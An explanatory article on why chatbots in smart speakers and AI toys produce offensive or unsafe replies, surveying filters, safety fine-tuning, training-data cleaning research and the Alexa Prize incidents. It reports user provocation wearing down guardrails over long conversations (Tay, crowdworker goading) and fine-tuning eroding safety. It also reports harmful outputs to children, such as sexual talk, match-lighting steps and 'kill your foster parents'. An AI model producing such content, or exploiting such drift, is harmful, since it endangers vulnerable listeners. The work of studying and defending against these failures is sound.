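# Chatbots in household devices: embarrassing and unsafe outputs, and how companies have tried to prevent them

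## How a talking device produces an answer

Smart speakers, toys, watches, tablets and cars can now hold open-ended conversations. Earlier voice assistants matched a spoken command to an action, such as playing a music track, according to Reid's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent* (2025). Mattel's Hello Barbie, a talking doll from 2015, sent a recording of the child's voice to a server, which picked the most relevant of thousands of scripted lines (New Statesman, 2025). The doll could give an irrelevant answer, but a writer had prepared every line it could play.

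Most of the newer devices use a language model, a program that has learned to predict the next piece of text and can therefore write its own replies. Toys from makers such as Curio and Bondu run on models similar to those in chatbots for adults, and have the same faults. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), a study of how children make sense of AI toys, lists inaccuracy, inappropriate content and unpredictable behaviour among them. A language model lets a doll talk about almost anything, but the company that makes the doll can no longer read each line before a child hears it.

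### From the question to the spoken reply

When a child asks a smart speaker why cats purr, the microphone is already on. Software in the speaker compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of a wake word, such as "Alexa", and by default sends no audio anywhere until it finds a match. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the device then streams the audio to Amazon's servers, where a more powerful program checks for the wake word again and ends the stream if it finds no match. The name "Alex", or an "Alexa" on television, can still start a recording by mistake. On Alexa+, the newest version of the assistant, Amazon also switches on a setting that lets people ask follow-up questions without repeating the wake word.

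Very little of the remaining work happens inside the device. *AI Teddy Bears*, one buyer's account of examining a cheap bear called Witpaw, reports that the bear contained a small computer, a speaker and a battery, but no chip that could run a language model. The bear reached its model over Wi-Fi, through a smart-home app that also kept the chat history.

On the server, speech recognition turns the audio into text. Conversation is harder to transcribe than commands because its sentences are longer and can combine words in many more ways. *Alexa Prize* (Khatri, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2018), an account of Amazon's contest for university-built chatbots, warns that errors at this stage carry through to later ones and produce wrong or incoherent replies.

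The device maker's software places a system prompt before the question and sends both to the language model. The system prompt is a set of hidden written instructions, such as "you are a friendly bear". According to Lawfare, these prompts generally set out the model's tone and intended purposes. They can have many layers. In ToyTalk, the research system behind *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), the software assembles an administrative directive, a safety directive, the character's profile, course material, guidance on tools, personality settings and rules about the output format, in that order. The model receives all of this as text, and its training makes it likely to follow the instructions but doesn't guarantee that it will. Witpaw's app let the owner rewrite the system prompt, but in that buyer's case the change had no effect.

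The conversation so far follows the system prompt. A language model keeps no memory between replies, so the software resends the earlier exchanges each time. As the conversation grows, the maker's instructions make up a smaller share of the text the model is continuing. This is one plausible reason for conversational drift, in which a chatbot's guardrails (the measures that keep its replies within bounds) weaken as a conversation gets longer. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, saw drift in two of the seven toys it tested in 2026, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

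The model then writes its reply piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation. Its training determines what counts as likely. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the program works through an enormous body of text. *What is an LLM?*, by the toymaker Curio, mentions books, articles, websites and code. At each point the program predicts the next piece, compares its prediction with the actual text, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the right piece more probable. It learns to predict insults on a forum in the same way as lines from an encyclopaedia. Later experiments measured how often such insults appear in a model's output.

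Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples or ratings. It makes the replies the company wants more likely, but it does not reliably erase what the model learned earlier.

Some systems use retrieval, in which the software fetches existing text, such as a web page or a forum comment, and either reads it out or gives it to the model as the basis for an answer. Khatri and colleagues describe chatbots that tried fixed rules first, then retrieval, and had a model write an answer only when both had failed.

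A filter is software that checks what the user says or what the model is about to say, and blocks or replaces it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers developers a check on the request before the main model runs and another on the output before it leaves the system. The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of forbidden words or phrases. Amazon's researchers tried this for the Alexa contest and found that a broad list blocked harmless replies, while a more selective one let bad replies through because a sentence can be offensive without containing an offensive word.

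They also tried classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into classes such as "offensive" and "acceptable". At the settings they reported, the classifiers caught 90 percent of profanity, 70 percent of racially offensive replies and only 40 percent of insults. Classifiers have improved a great deal since 2018, but it still makes sense that profanity is the easiest to catch and insults the hardest, because insults depend more on context.

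Finally, a synthetic voice speaks the reply. How much a filter can do at this stage depends on the system's design. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes a chain of separate stages (speech to text, the model's work, text to speech) in which the developer can hold back the voice until the answer has passed every check. Another design uses a single model that takes in audio and responds in speech. In that design, OpenAI's software by default checks the output every 100 characters or when the text ends. Because speaking takes longer than generating text, the check usually, but not always, catches a violation before the user hears it. The transcript of the user's words may also arrive after the model has begun its reply, according to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, so a filter that depends on the transcript can start late.

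### How unwanted words reach the loudspeaker

Unwanted words can get through this chain by three routes. The examples here are invented.

- The device reads out text that it fetched: a child asks what a volcano is, and the speaker recites a popular forum comment, swear words included.
- The model composes text resembling what it was trained on: a man asks who won the match, and the reply adds a sneer at the losing side's fans.
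- The user leads the model there: a ten-year-old asks a toy bear to play a pirate, then a ruder pirate, until the bear swears.

The fix depends on how the device produced the bad answer. If it read out a forum comment word for word, as happened with Amazon's Alexa between 2017 and 2021, fine-tuning won't help, and the company has to choose its sources better or filter what the device fetches. If the model composed the text itself, the company can clean the training data or fine-tune the model. If a user kept pushing until the model gave a bad answer, the instructions and filters have to hold up over a long conversation, which is harder to test than a single question.

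Companies had an early warning about persistent users from Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Tay's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as IBTimes UK reported in *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Users found that they could tell Tay to repeat whatever they wrote, and some dictated hateful messages to it. According to Neowin, many of Tay's own replies on taboo subjects were also extremely offensive.

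Microsoft took Tay down within 24 hours. On March 25, its head of research, Peter Lee, wrote that the company was "deeply sorry", as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). Lee said Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, the company accidentally put the bot back on Twitter during a test, and Tay posted about drugs before Microsoft shut it down again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

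In 2022, the *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* still called Tay one of the first and best-known examples of a chatbot that generates harmful content.

### What a household device changes

Tay's posts appeared on a screen under the bot's name. A web page shows its address and a forum comment shows its author, but a talking device delivers both in the same voice, whether Alexa's or the bear's, so listeners naturally take the words for the company's own. An Alexa owner can later read a transcript of the request and reply in the app, which helps in tracing a mistake but doesn't help the person who heard it at the time.

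Children have even less basis for judging an answer. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* warns that they may trust AI-generated content too much because it can feel authoritative and emotionally safe. In a survey of 1,000 UK parents for BSI's *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026), only 46 percent thought that their child could tell AI from a human.

The device also has little information about who is speaking. A website can at least ask for a date of birth and tie the answer to one account, whereas a household speaker answers a parent, a visiting cousin and a four-year-old, often within a few minutes. A reply that suits one of them may not suit another.

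Speech recognition also makes errors, and it does worse with small children. The language model can sometimes correct them. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (2025) describes a Swedish test in which a preschool child playing a guessing game with a robot answered "tigel". The speech recogniser passed on "dig", but the language model had the clue about a striped animal in its conversation history and still inferred that the child meant "tiger".

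A speech recognition error can also make a device treat a harmless question as an emergency. In *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (2026), Stan describes how a BBC reporter asked a plush toy, meant for children as young as three, to define the word "sexual". The toy apparently misheard and replied as if the reporter were thinking of suicide, advising them to call the emergency services. That advice would be reasonable for a person in danger.

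### Embarrassing and unsafe outputs

An embarrassing output offends people or damages the company's name, while an unsafe one could lead to someone getting hurt. Raicu's *Bunnies that Switch Voices, Sunflowers that Claim to Be Cacti* discusses an embarrassing case that NBC News found. When testers asked a plush toy whether Taiwan is a country, it repeatedly lowered its voice and said that Taiwan is part of China. That answer doesn't physically harm anyone, but it may well lead a parent to return the toy.

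*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) distinguishes three problems: a chatbot may generate harmful content (the "Tay effect"), respond badly to a user's harmful content (the "ELIZA effect", named after an early chatbot), or give unsafe advice when safety is at stake (the "impostor effect"). What counts as a Tay effect can depend on the audience, and what counts as an ELIZA effect may depend on cultural norms. Unsafe advice often causes measurable harm, such as physical injury.

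When the user is a child, embarrassing and unsafe replies overlap, and sexual talk from a toy is both. The distinction still helps in judging remedies, because an unsafe reply can be polite. One toy in PIRG's 2026 tests explained how to light a match and added that it was important to do it safely. A swear-word filter would not block that reply, and the same reply would be fine for an adult lighting a candle.

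### Who is responsible

The model provider, which trains the language model and sells access to it, has the most technical control. It can fine-tune the model, run its own filters and cut off a customer, but it may know little about its customers. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that PIRG's staff signed up as developers with five providers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each time.

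OpenAI bars children under 13 from its own chatbot but lets several toymakers use its models, and it has told PIRG that keeping minors safe is the toymakers' job. It also says it runs classifiers and acts against developers who break its rules. RJ Cross of PIRG objects that companies with no child-safe chatbot of their own let anyone with a credit card make a children's product from the same technology. Cross has the stronger argument on prevention. Enforcement after the fact can work, but a provider that never asks what a customer is building will tend to find out from a news report. Google forbids the use of its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use them.

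The device maker makes most of the practical decisions, including which model to use, what the system prompt says and which filters to add. But the maker can be hard to identify. The BBC asked the website that sold the plush toy, people in the industry and several companies it suspected, but never learned who made the toy.

When the maker is out of reach, the retailer may be the only party left to act. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew toys that PIRG, an outside group, had tested and then flagged in November 2026, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026).

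Parents come last in the chain and have the least information. Researchers at the University of Cambridge advise them to keep AI toys in shared rooms, where an adult can follow the conversation, but in BSI's survey more than half of parents said they would let a child use an AI toy or device unsupervised. Testing a toy before giving it to a child helps only for a while, because the model runs on a server, where a company can change it after the sale. Pendley (2026) warns in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* that a bear bought in November may have changed by February.

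## Experiments on why internet-trained models say offensive things

Language models learn to continue text in the tone it already has, so a model that finishes a polite email politely will also finish a rant with more ranting. Pretraining rewards the model only for predicting what comes next, and in internet text the tone so far helps predict that. Angry comments attract angry replies, for example, and recipes rarely become angry partway through.

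*GLaM* (2021), Google's paper on one of its early large models, found that the more toxic the opening researchers supplied, the more toxic the model's continuation tended to be. In this research, toxicity usually means a score from Perspective, a classifier that estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude or disrespectful enough to leave the conversation.

A rude user gets a rude reply because the model matches the user's tone. But an offensive reply to a polite user is a bigger worry for a company that sells speakers or toys.

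### Offensive endings to harmless openings

To find out how often that happens, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, built a set of 100,000 sentence openings. They collected sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored each one for toxicity with Perspective, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They cut every sentence in two and had models continue from the first half. About 77,000 of the openings counted as harmless because Perspective rated them less than 50 percent likely to be toxic.

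Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, each wrote 25 short continuations of every opening. The researchers took the score of the most toxic continuation for each opening and averaged these scores across all openings, calling the result expected maximum toxicity. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-3 scored 0.75 after toxic openings and 0.52 after harmless ones. Depending on the model, 44 to 60 percent of harmless openings led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. For GPT-3, the share was 50 percent.

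A worst-of-25 measure suits a company whose product will answer millions of questions, but it makes the risk to one listener sound higher than it is. GPT-3's 50 percent corresponds to an average of at least 2.7 toxic continuations per hundred. Even that rate probably overstates the risk for household questions, because at least a third of the harmless openings came from sentences that were toxic in full. The harmless openings that led every model to produce toxic text often contained an opening quotation mark or ended with a phrase such as "full of".

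Gehman and colleagues then looked for the source in the training text. GPT-2 was trained on about eight million web documents, and Perspective rated 4.3 percent of them toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities. At least 63,000 of the documents had been shared in communities that Reddit has banned or restricted. So a small share of toxic text is enough for a model to pick up the style. Books can also be a source. GPT-1 was trained on books, which also contained a lot of toxic text, and it had the highest rate of toxic output of the models tested when given harmless openings.

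The researchers also tried several remedies on GPT-2. Blocking a list of swear words only slightly reduced the share of harmless openings that led to a toxic continuation, from 48 to 43 percent. Further training on non-toxic documents cut it to 23 percent.

### Agreeing with an offensive user

A chatbot can also cause offence by agreeing with an offensive comment, even if its own words are inoffensive. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 and DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit conversations, each add a reply to the same 2,000 Reddit threads. Crowdworkers marked which comments were offensive and whether each reply agreed with the comments before it.

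People on Reddit agreed with 42 percent of offensive comments and only 13 percent of inoffensive ones. Both models showed a weaker form of the same pattern, and were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one. The researchers suspect that Reddit users mostly ignore an offensive comment unless they share its view. If so, the models learned from a skewed sample, because people who were put off by a comment and ignored it left no reply to learn from. The crowdworkers often differed over what counted as agreement, so the exact percentages are less certain than the gap between them.

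Facebook's Blender learned from Reddit and was then fine-tuned on polite conversations, but it still agreed with offensive comments. In a test on 250 offensive threads, human judges found 13.6 percent of Blender's replies offensive, against 26 percent for DialoGPT. But Blender agreed with the offensive comment 26 percent of the time, and DialoGPT only 21 percent. Many of Blender's replies were friendly and began with something like "I know right?" A version of DialoGPT with extra training on inoffensive, neutral replies agreed only 17 percent of the time.

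DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data. The model still produced offensive replies, but only 3 percent of them contained profanity, compared with 66 percent of offensive replies by Reddit users.

### Dangerous advice, and why cleaner data may not prevent it

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* describes three failures, and these experiments cover two of them: saying something offensive first and agreeing with a user's offensive statement. The third is giving dangerous advice as if from an expert. The paper's example comes from an earlier study of voice assistants, in which a participant told Siri that they were taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks they could have that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., which the participant took to mean that drinking until ten was fine. The study's researchers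 rated the potential harm as death.

The paper argues that better data and modelling could stop a bot from starting the offence, but that preventing the other two failures requires the system to recognise the situation it is in. For example, "I agree with you!" is harmless unless it follows a hateful remark. In an experiment the paper cites, a chatbot trained on filtered conversations produced less offensive text but still responded badly to abuse, sometimes by flirting and sometimes by becoming aggressive. The paper also quotes an estimate that abuse makes up between 5 and 30 percent of what users say to chatbots.

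### Filters compared with safety training

Developers can help a chatbot system recognise unsafe content by adding a separate filter or by training the model itself to do so. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches at Facebook in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, using the chatbot Blender.

In the filtered version, a classifier checked both the user's message and the bot's reply. If it flagged either one, the bot changed the subject by proposing a random safe topic. For the other version, the team ran a classifier over the training conversations, replaced the reply with a change of subject wherever the classifier found something unsafe, and fine-tuned the model on the result. That model could then avoid unsafe replies without a filter.

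For the test, crowdworkers tried to goad several bots into unsafe replies in 14-turn conversations. The team set aside 180 of these dialogues, had each version of Blender reply to them, and asked three people to judge every reply.

| Version of Blender | Acceptable replies under provocation |
|---|---|
| No safety measure | 55.0% |
| Safety fine-tuned into the model | 75.6–78.3% |
| Filter | 87.2% |
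| Filter trained on provocations | 94.4% |
| The same, plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% |

Neither approach made the bot noticeably less engaging. The filter trained on provocations caused few false alarms, changing the subject in only 0.3 percent of replies during ordinary chat. Adding the topic filter, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and medical advice, raised that share to 4.8 percent. Word lists again helped little, reducing the share of Blender's replies to Reddit comments that a classifier flagged from 10 percent to only 8 or 9 percent. The model could still produce unsafe replies using only permitted words.

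The filters clearly worked best, but 94.4 percent is probably higher than a product on sale would achieve, because the filter was trained on the same kind of provocation that the test contained, and users invent new kinds. The crowdworkers also got better at eliciting unsafe replies as a conversation went on. Xu and colleagues thought the workers were discovering each bot's weak points, which may be another cause of conversational drift.

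Changing the subject is also a poor response to someone in danger. It works for a racist joke, but a child who says they have swallowed something needs a direct reply. The study did not cover replies to people who talk about harming themselves.

### Whether to remove bad text from pretraining

Keeping unwanted text out of the training data seems simpler. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes three main ways to do this: excluding whole websites, dropping documents that contain listed words, and scoring each document with a classifier. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) mentions a website blocklist with 4.6 million addresses, aimed at spam and adult content.

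Removing offensive messages from training data reduces unprovoked rudeness. Xu and colleagues trained small models on Reddit text with and without the messages their classifier flagged. Removing those messages cut the share of flagged replies from 15.9 to 5.8 percent. However, they warned that a model trained without offensive language may respond badly when a user uses it, for instance by copying it.

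More recent experiments support that warning. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for safety and trained models on different mixtures of it. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. The researchers then gave every model ordinary safety fine-tuning, fine-tuned it again on school maths problems, and counted how often it complied with harmful requests.

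The model trained on unfiltered web text complied 38.8 percent of the time, and the one trained only on the safest text did worse, at 43.8 percent. The researchers think the second model hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen them.

The team got better results by putting the difficult subjects back in a different form, using a language model to rewrite harmful pages with context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. With this material, compliance fell to 33.6 percent. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1 percent, and adding texts that explain why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20 percent. In a further version, the team marked unsafe passages with a warning tag during pretraining, then steered the finished model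 away from wording likely to lead to the tag. That version complied about 8 percent of the time.

All the models looked about equally safe before they were fine-tuned on the maths problems. The fine-tuning nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's compliance rate, even though the problems contained nothing harmful. The rate rose only slightly in the models with safer pretraining. In the same way, a toymaker that fine-tunes a provider's model to sound like a bear could unintentionally weaken its safety training.

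Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when the rewritten texts and refusals entered training. Straight after pretraining, the model that had seen only safe text was again the least safe. With ordinary text generation, the safest models were those that started on the new material 20 or 60 percent of the way through pretraining. The two papers share several authors and much of their data, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

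### The case for keeping some of it

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and deliberately added abusive text to the training data. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. The 4chan share ranged from zero to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points.

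The researchers reason that a model has more concepts to represent than separate internal directions to represent them in, so rare concepts overlap with unrelated ones. In a toy model, the overlap shrank as they added examples of the rare concept. If a language model has seen little toxic text, pushing it away from toxicity may also push it away from unrelated concepts. With more examples, toxicity gets a clearer direction, and a developer can suppress it with less damage.

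The table gives toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on a sample of the openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*. "Preference training" means fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse replies, and "steering" means shifting the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text.

| Correction | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Written instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
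| Fine-tuning on example replies | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Training on 4chan made the raw model clearly more toxic, but every correction then worked better on it. The benefit was only about two points with fine-tuning on example replies, while preference training more than halved the toxicity score. Strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and under steering, toxicity began to rise again once the 4chan share of the training data passed 10 percent.

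Li and colleagues agree with Maini and colleagues that a model should know what abuse looks like, but they differ on whether it should learn this from the raw text or from a version with explanations. For a children's product, the explained version seems the better choice. A model that has learned from raw abuse depends entirely on later correction, which can wear off, as it did in the maths experiment.

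Other experiments support removing toxic text from training data. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), researchers removed every toxic sentence, about 3 percent of the total, from a small training set. Bias fell significantly and performance fell slightly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance by as much but reduced bias less, so the larger drop in bias came from removing the toxic text itself. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a more selective method that finds the individual words in the training data that contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. It reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten compared with an uncorrected model, and by up to a factor of three compared with standard correction methods.

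Much of the disagreement may arise because the studies tried to prevent different behaviours. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering training data suppressed chosen capabilities in models with 6.9 billion parameters, even when researchers later tried to train them back in. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. This is plausible because a model can't recite a procedure it has never read, but it can be rude using ordinary words, and it needs some knowledge of bigotry to avoid agreeing with it. Filtering therefore looks more promising for preventing dangerous instructions than for preventing agreement with an offensive user.

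### What cleaning costs speakers of minority dialects

All of these methods rely on a person or a classifier to decide which text is bad, and those decisions are consistently biased. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four common detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured how well the model handled harmless tweets, including those in African-American English and those that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", and equivalent tweets in white-aligned English.

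The main measure was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One detoxification method roughly doubled perplexity on white-aligned tweets and more than quadrupled it on tweets that mentioned minorities. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English, and at the strongest setting of another method it was almost 400 times as high. Human judges also found that detoxified models continued openings in African-American English less well and tended to wander off topic.

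The researchers traced the problem to the labels. Crowdworkers who don't know the dialect often mislabel it as rude. And because much online abuse is aimed at minorities, a classifier learns to associate the names of those groups with abuse. A household speaker could therefore understand some families worse than others, or change the subject when a child mentions their religion.

Pretraining filters can do the same. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the blocklist used to filter C4, a widely used collection of web text, disproportionately removes African-American language. The 4chan experiment also used C4 as its "clean" text.

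Newer tools still give conflicting results about what is unsafe. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared filters for training data with classifiers that check a finished model's conversations. An advertisement for cannabis sweets passed the training filters, but two of the three conversation classifiers labeled it unsafe and the third labeled it controversial. Human reviewers worried that removing other disputed sentences would deprive the model of useful health information or some political points of view.

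### How far current models still fail

The models in the 2020 and 2021 experiments are now outdated, as are many of their numbers. Developers today combine the methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual and other "not safe for work" material before pretraining, then training a separate copy of the model on safety alone. The final model learned from both that copy and a more capable one.

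Unprovoked offensive output seems to be the problem that has improved most. For the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google tested its Gemma 4 models without safety filters and found minimal violations of its content policies at every model size. The report also describes major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety. Google was testing its own models, but the results are much better than GPT-3's record on harmless prompts. A current, properly fine-tuned model is unlikely to answer a polite question with an insult. The risk is higher if a device maker has fine-tuned the model again or told it to play a rude character.

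The low violation counts are weaker evidence that models now agree less with offensive users. Google's policies for Gemma 4 cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and the sexual exploitation of children. A reply that agrees with a user's prejudice may not appear to violate any of these policies unless the evaluator also reads the user's message. The experiments with safe-only pretraining suggest that cleaner data alone won't solve the problem.

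Google's ban on instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm covers some dangerous advice, and the company found few violations of that ban too. But such a policy has to suit a general audience. To withhold match-lighting instructions like those in PIRG's tests, the model would need information showing that the user is a small child, which cleaning its training data can't provide.

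## Alexa repeats Reddit and a web page, 2017 to 2021

Cleaning a model's training data does not filter text that a device looks up and reads aloud. Amazon's Alexa has read out harmful text this way at least twice. In 2017 it told a customer to kill his foster parents, repeating a line from Reddit. In December 2021 it told a ten-year-old girl to touch a coin to a live plug, repeating a line from a community news website. People had written both lines, and Alexa repeated them without the surrounding text.

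### The Alexa Prize

Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a contest for universities, in September 2016. Student teams built socialbots, Amazon's word for chatbots made for open-ended conversation. The long-term goal was a bot that could hold a coherent and engaging conversation for 20 minutes. Fifteen bots went live on customers' speakers in May 2017. An owner who said "Alexa, let's chat" heard a short introduction and then got one of the bots at random. At the end, Amazon asked for a rating from one to five stars. The bot did not reveal which university had built it, so that the name wouldn't influence the rating.

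Ram, Gabriel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Conversational AI*, Amazon's account of the first contest, that Amazon turned the customer's speech into text and the bot's text back into speech, while the students' software did everything in between. A line that a student's program had found on the internet therefore sounded like Alexa's own. The spoken introduction mentioned that universities were building the bots, but a child who walked in halfway through wouldn't have heard it.

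Customers talked to the bots for more than 40,000 hours in 2017. Their ratings alone decided two of the three finalists, so the teams had good reason to make their bots lively. Most of the conversational text available to them came from internet forums and film subtitles. Ram and colleagues warned that a forum reply often becomes inappropriate when software takes it out of context.

### How MILABOT chose a reply

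MILABOT, the University of Montreal's entry, is a well-documented example of how a socialbot produced its replies. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes its 22 components, each of which could propose a reply. Some filled in templates, one passed factual questions to an Amazon answering service, one searched the web, and several fetched comments from Reddit.

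When a customer spoke, the software collected proposed replies from all the components. If one of the replies had priority, such as the stock answer to "What is your name?", the bot used it. Otherwise a model scored the replies, and the bot typically spoke the one with the highest score.

The Reddit components chose replies mostly by similarity. They stored old Reddit conversations and compared the current conversation with the text that had come before each stored comment. From the 10 to 50 closest matches, a neural network picked the comment that seemed most likely to come next. This method finds comments on the right subject, but it cannot detect that a comment was a joke between two people or a reply to something further up the page.

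The team published some of the proposed replies. When a user named Star Wars as a favourite film, a template component proposed asking what they had liked about the robots, and a Reddit component proposed "Now whisper it to me, one more time bby." When a user had just mentioned owning two rabbits, the Reddit component proposed "bye doggie".

The one component that composed new sentences did no better. It answered the rabbit owner with "How about the American family of it?" In 2017, retrieving a sentence that a person had written was often the only way to get a fluent one.

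So a lot depended on the scoring model, a small neural network that took in 1,458 numbers describing the conversation and the proposed reply. Some recorded whether the reply shared a word with the user's last remark, whether it contained a question word, or which component had proposed it. None directly measured whether the reply was offensive or dangerous. The team trained the model on almost 200,000 ratings from crowdworkers, who judged how appropriate each reply was on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers replaced swear words with stars before the workers saw the replies.

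With this training, the model chose far fewer very poor replies than random selection did. The workers had still rated about 46 percent of its choices "poor" or "very poor". Most of these were probably only irrelevant, but a system that often fails to reject irrelevant replies will sometimes let through a shocking one.

The team also trained other versions of the scoring model and compared them in tests with real customers. One version learned to choose safe responses, mostly templates. Another more often chose Google results and text from the *Washington Post*, which had more content but could derail the conversation. In the first test, customers gave the riskier version 3.15 stars and the safer one 2.86. In the second, the safer version scored slightly higher, and in the third there was almost no difference. These results are too mixed to show that customers prefer riskier responses, but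 they gave the team, which was competing for high ratings, little reason to stop using text from the web.

Serban and colleagues also noticed from the transcripts that many of MILABOT's users seemed to be children or teenagers. They suspected this was why conversations about animals, films and food got better ratings than those about politics.

### "Kill your foster parents"

The contest's most notorious reply came in 2017, when Alexa told a customer, "Kill your foster parents." The customer wrote a harsh review on Amazon's website, calling the experience "a whole new level of creepy". The reply became public in December 2018, when Reuters reported it (Dastin, 2018). People familiar with Amazon's investigation told Reuters that the bot had quoted a Reddit post without its context.

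Reuters did not name the bot, and there is no evidence that it was MILABOT, but a similar design could easily produce such a reply. If the customer had mentioned his foster parents, a search for similar conversations would find Reddit threads about foster parents. A comment containing that phrase would then score higher if the scoring model rewarded shared words. The comment may have been a joke, advice about a video game or abuse, but it would be impossible to tell which without the rest of the thread.

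A blocklist could easily miss it too, because people also use "kill" about time, weeds and batteries, and the other three words are ordinary. In 2017 Amazon still relied on a blocklist to monitor the bots.

Amazon told VICE News that the teams trained their models on changing data, some of it from the internet, and that a bot "may accidentally ingest or learn from something inappropriate". This explanation fits some of the contest's problems, but not this one very well. If the bot was quoting the post, as Reuters' sources said, it didn't need to have learned anything from it.

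Reuters described several other incidents:

- Bots chatted with customers about sex acts, and one held forth on dog defecation.
- A team from Heriot-Watt University in Scotland found that its bot developed a nasty personality after training on Reddit comments. The team added guardrails, but the bot still recited the Wikipedia entry on masturbation to a customer.
- One bot described sexual intercourse using words such as "deeper", which are harmless in most sentences.
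- In July 2018, Amazon discovered that a hacker in China had broken into one of the bots. The hacker obtained a digital key that could have unlocked transcripts of conversations, without the users' names.

Choosing better sources would have prevented the foster-parents reply, but not the Wikipedia case. Although Wikipedia is a much more respectable source than Reddit, it also contains articles that a company wouldn't want its speaker to recite to whoever is in the room.

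The damage to Amazon seems to have been mostly bad publicity. Three of Reuters' sources said that Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, had occasionally ordered staff to shut down a bot. One said that Bezos had approved using customers as test subjects, and that Amazon accepted the risk of public blunders to improve Alexa faster. Amazon wouldn't discuss the individual cases, but called such replies "quite rare" given that millions of customers had used the bots. It opened applications for a third round of the contest the following March.

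### How Amazon and the teams responded

During the 2017 contest, Amazon used software to check the conversations for profane or offensive replies. When it found one, Amazon switched the bot off and notified the students, who could bring it back once they had fixed the problem and at least six hours had passed. Ram and colleagues also urged teams to clean their data and to filter replies broadly. If a customer brought up sex, the bots were supposed to suggest another topic.

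Switching a bot off after a bad reply protects only later customers. Rohit Prasad, the head scientist for Alexa, admitted to Reuters, "We are mostly reacting at this stage". For the 2018 contest, Amazon therefore gave the teams a classifier that could check a reply before Alexa spoke it.

Several teams used Amazon's classifier, and others used their own methods, which *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) summarises. Three teams only checked replies for profanity. The team behind a bot called Eve divided its blocklist into words that are always offensive, words that often appear in offensive remarks, and words that might upset a particular person, which the bot would use only with that person's permission. The Heriot-Watt team labelled real contest conversations and trained a classifier to recognise abuse from users, so that its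 bot could change the subject.

*Tartan* (2018) describes a classifier trained on four years of Reddit comments, using the "controversiality" score that Reddit attaches to each one. The classifier was meant to make the bot more careful whenever a conversation became more controversial than usual.

### A filter trained on Reddit

Amazon also trained its classifier on Reddit data. The researchers needed millions of examples of offensive and harmless conversation, and nobody had labelled that many by hand. In *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision*, Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2018) instead used two weak filters to label the training data for a stronger one.

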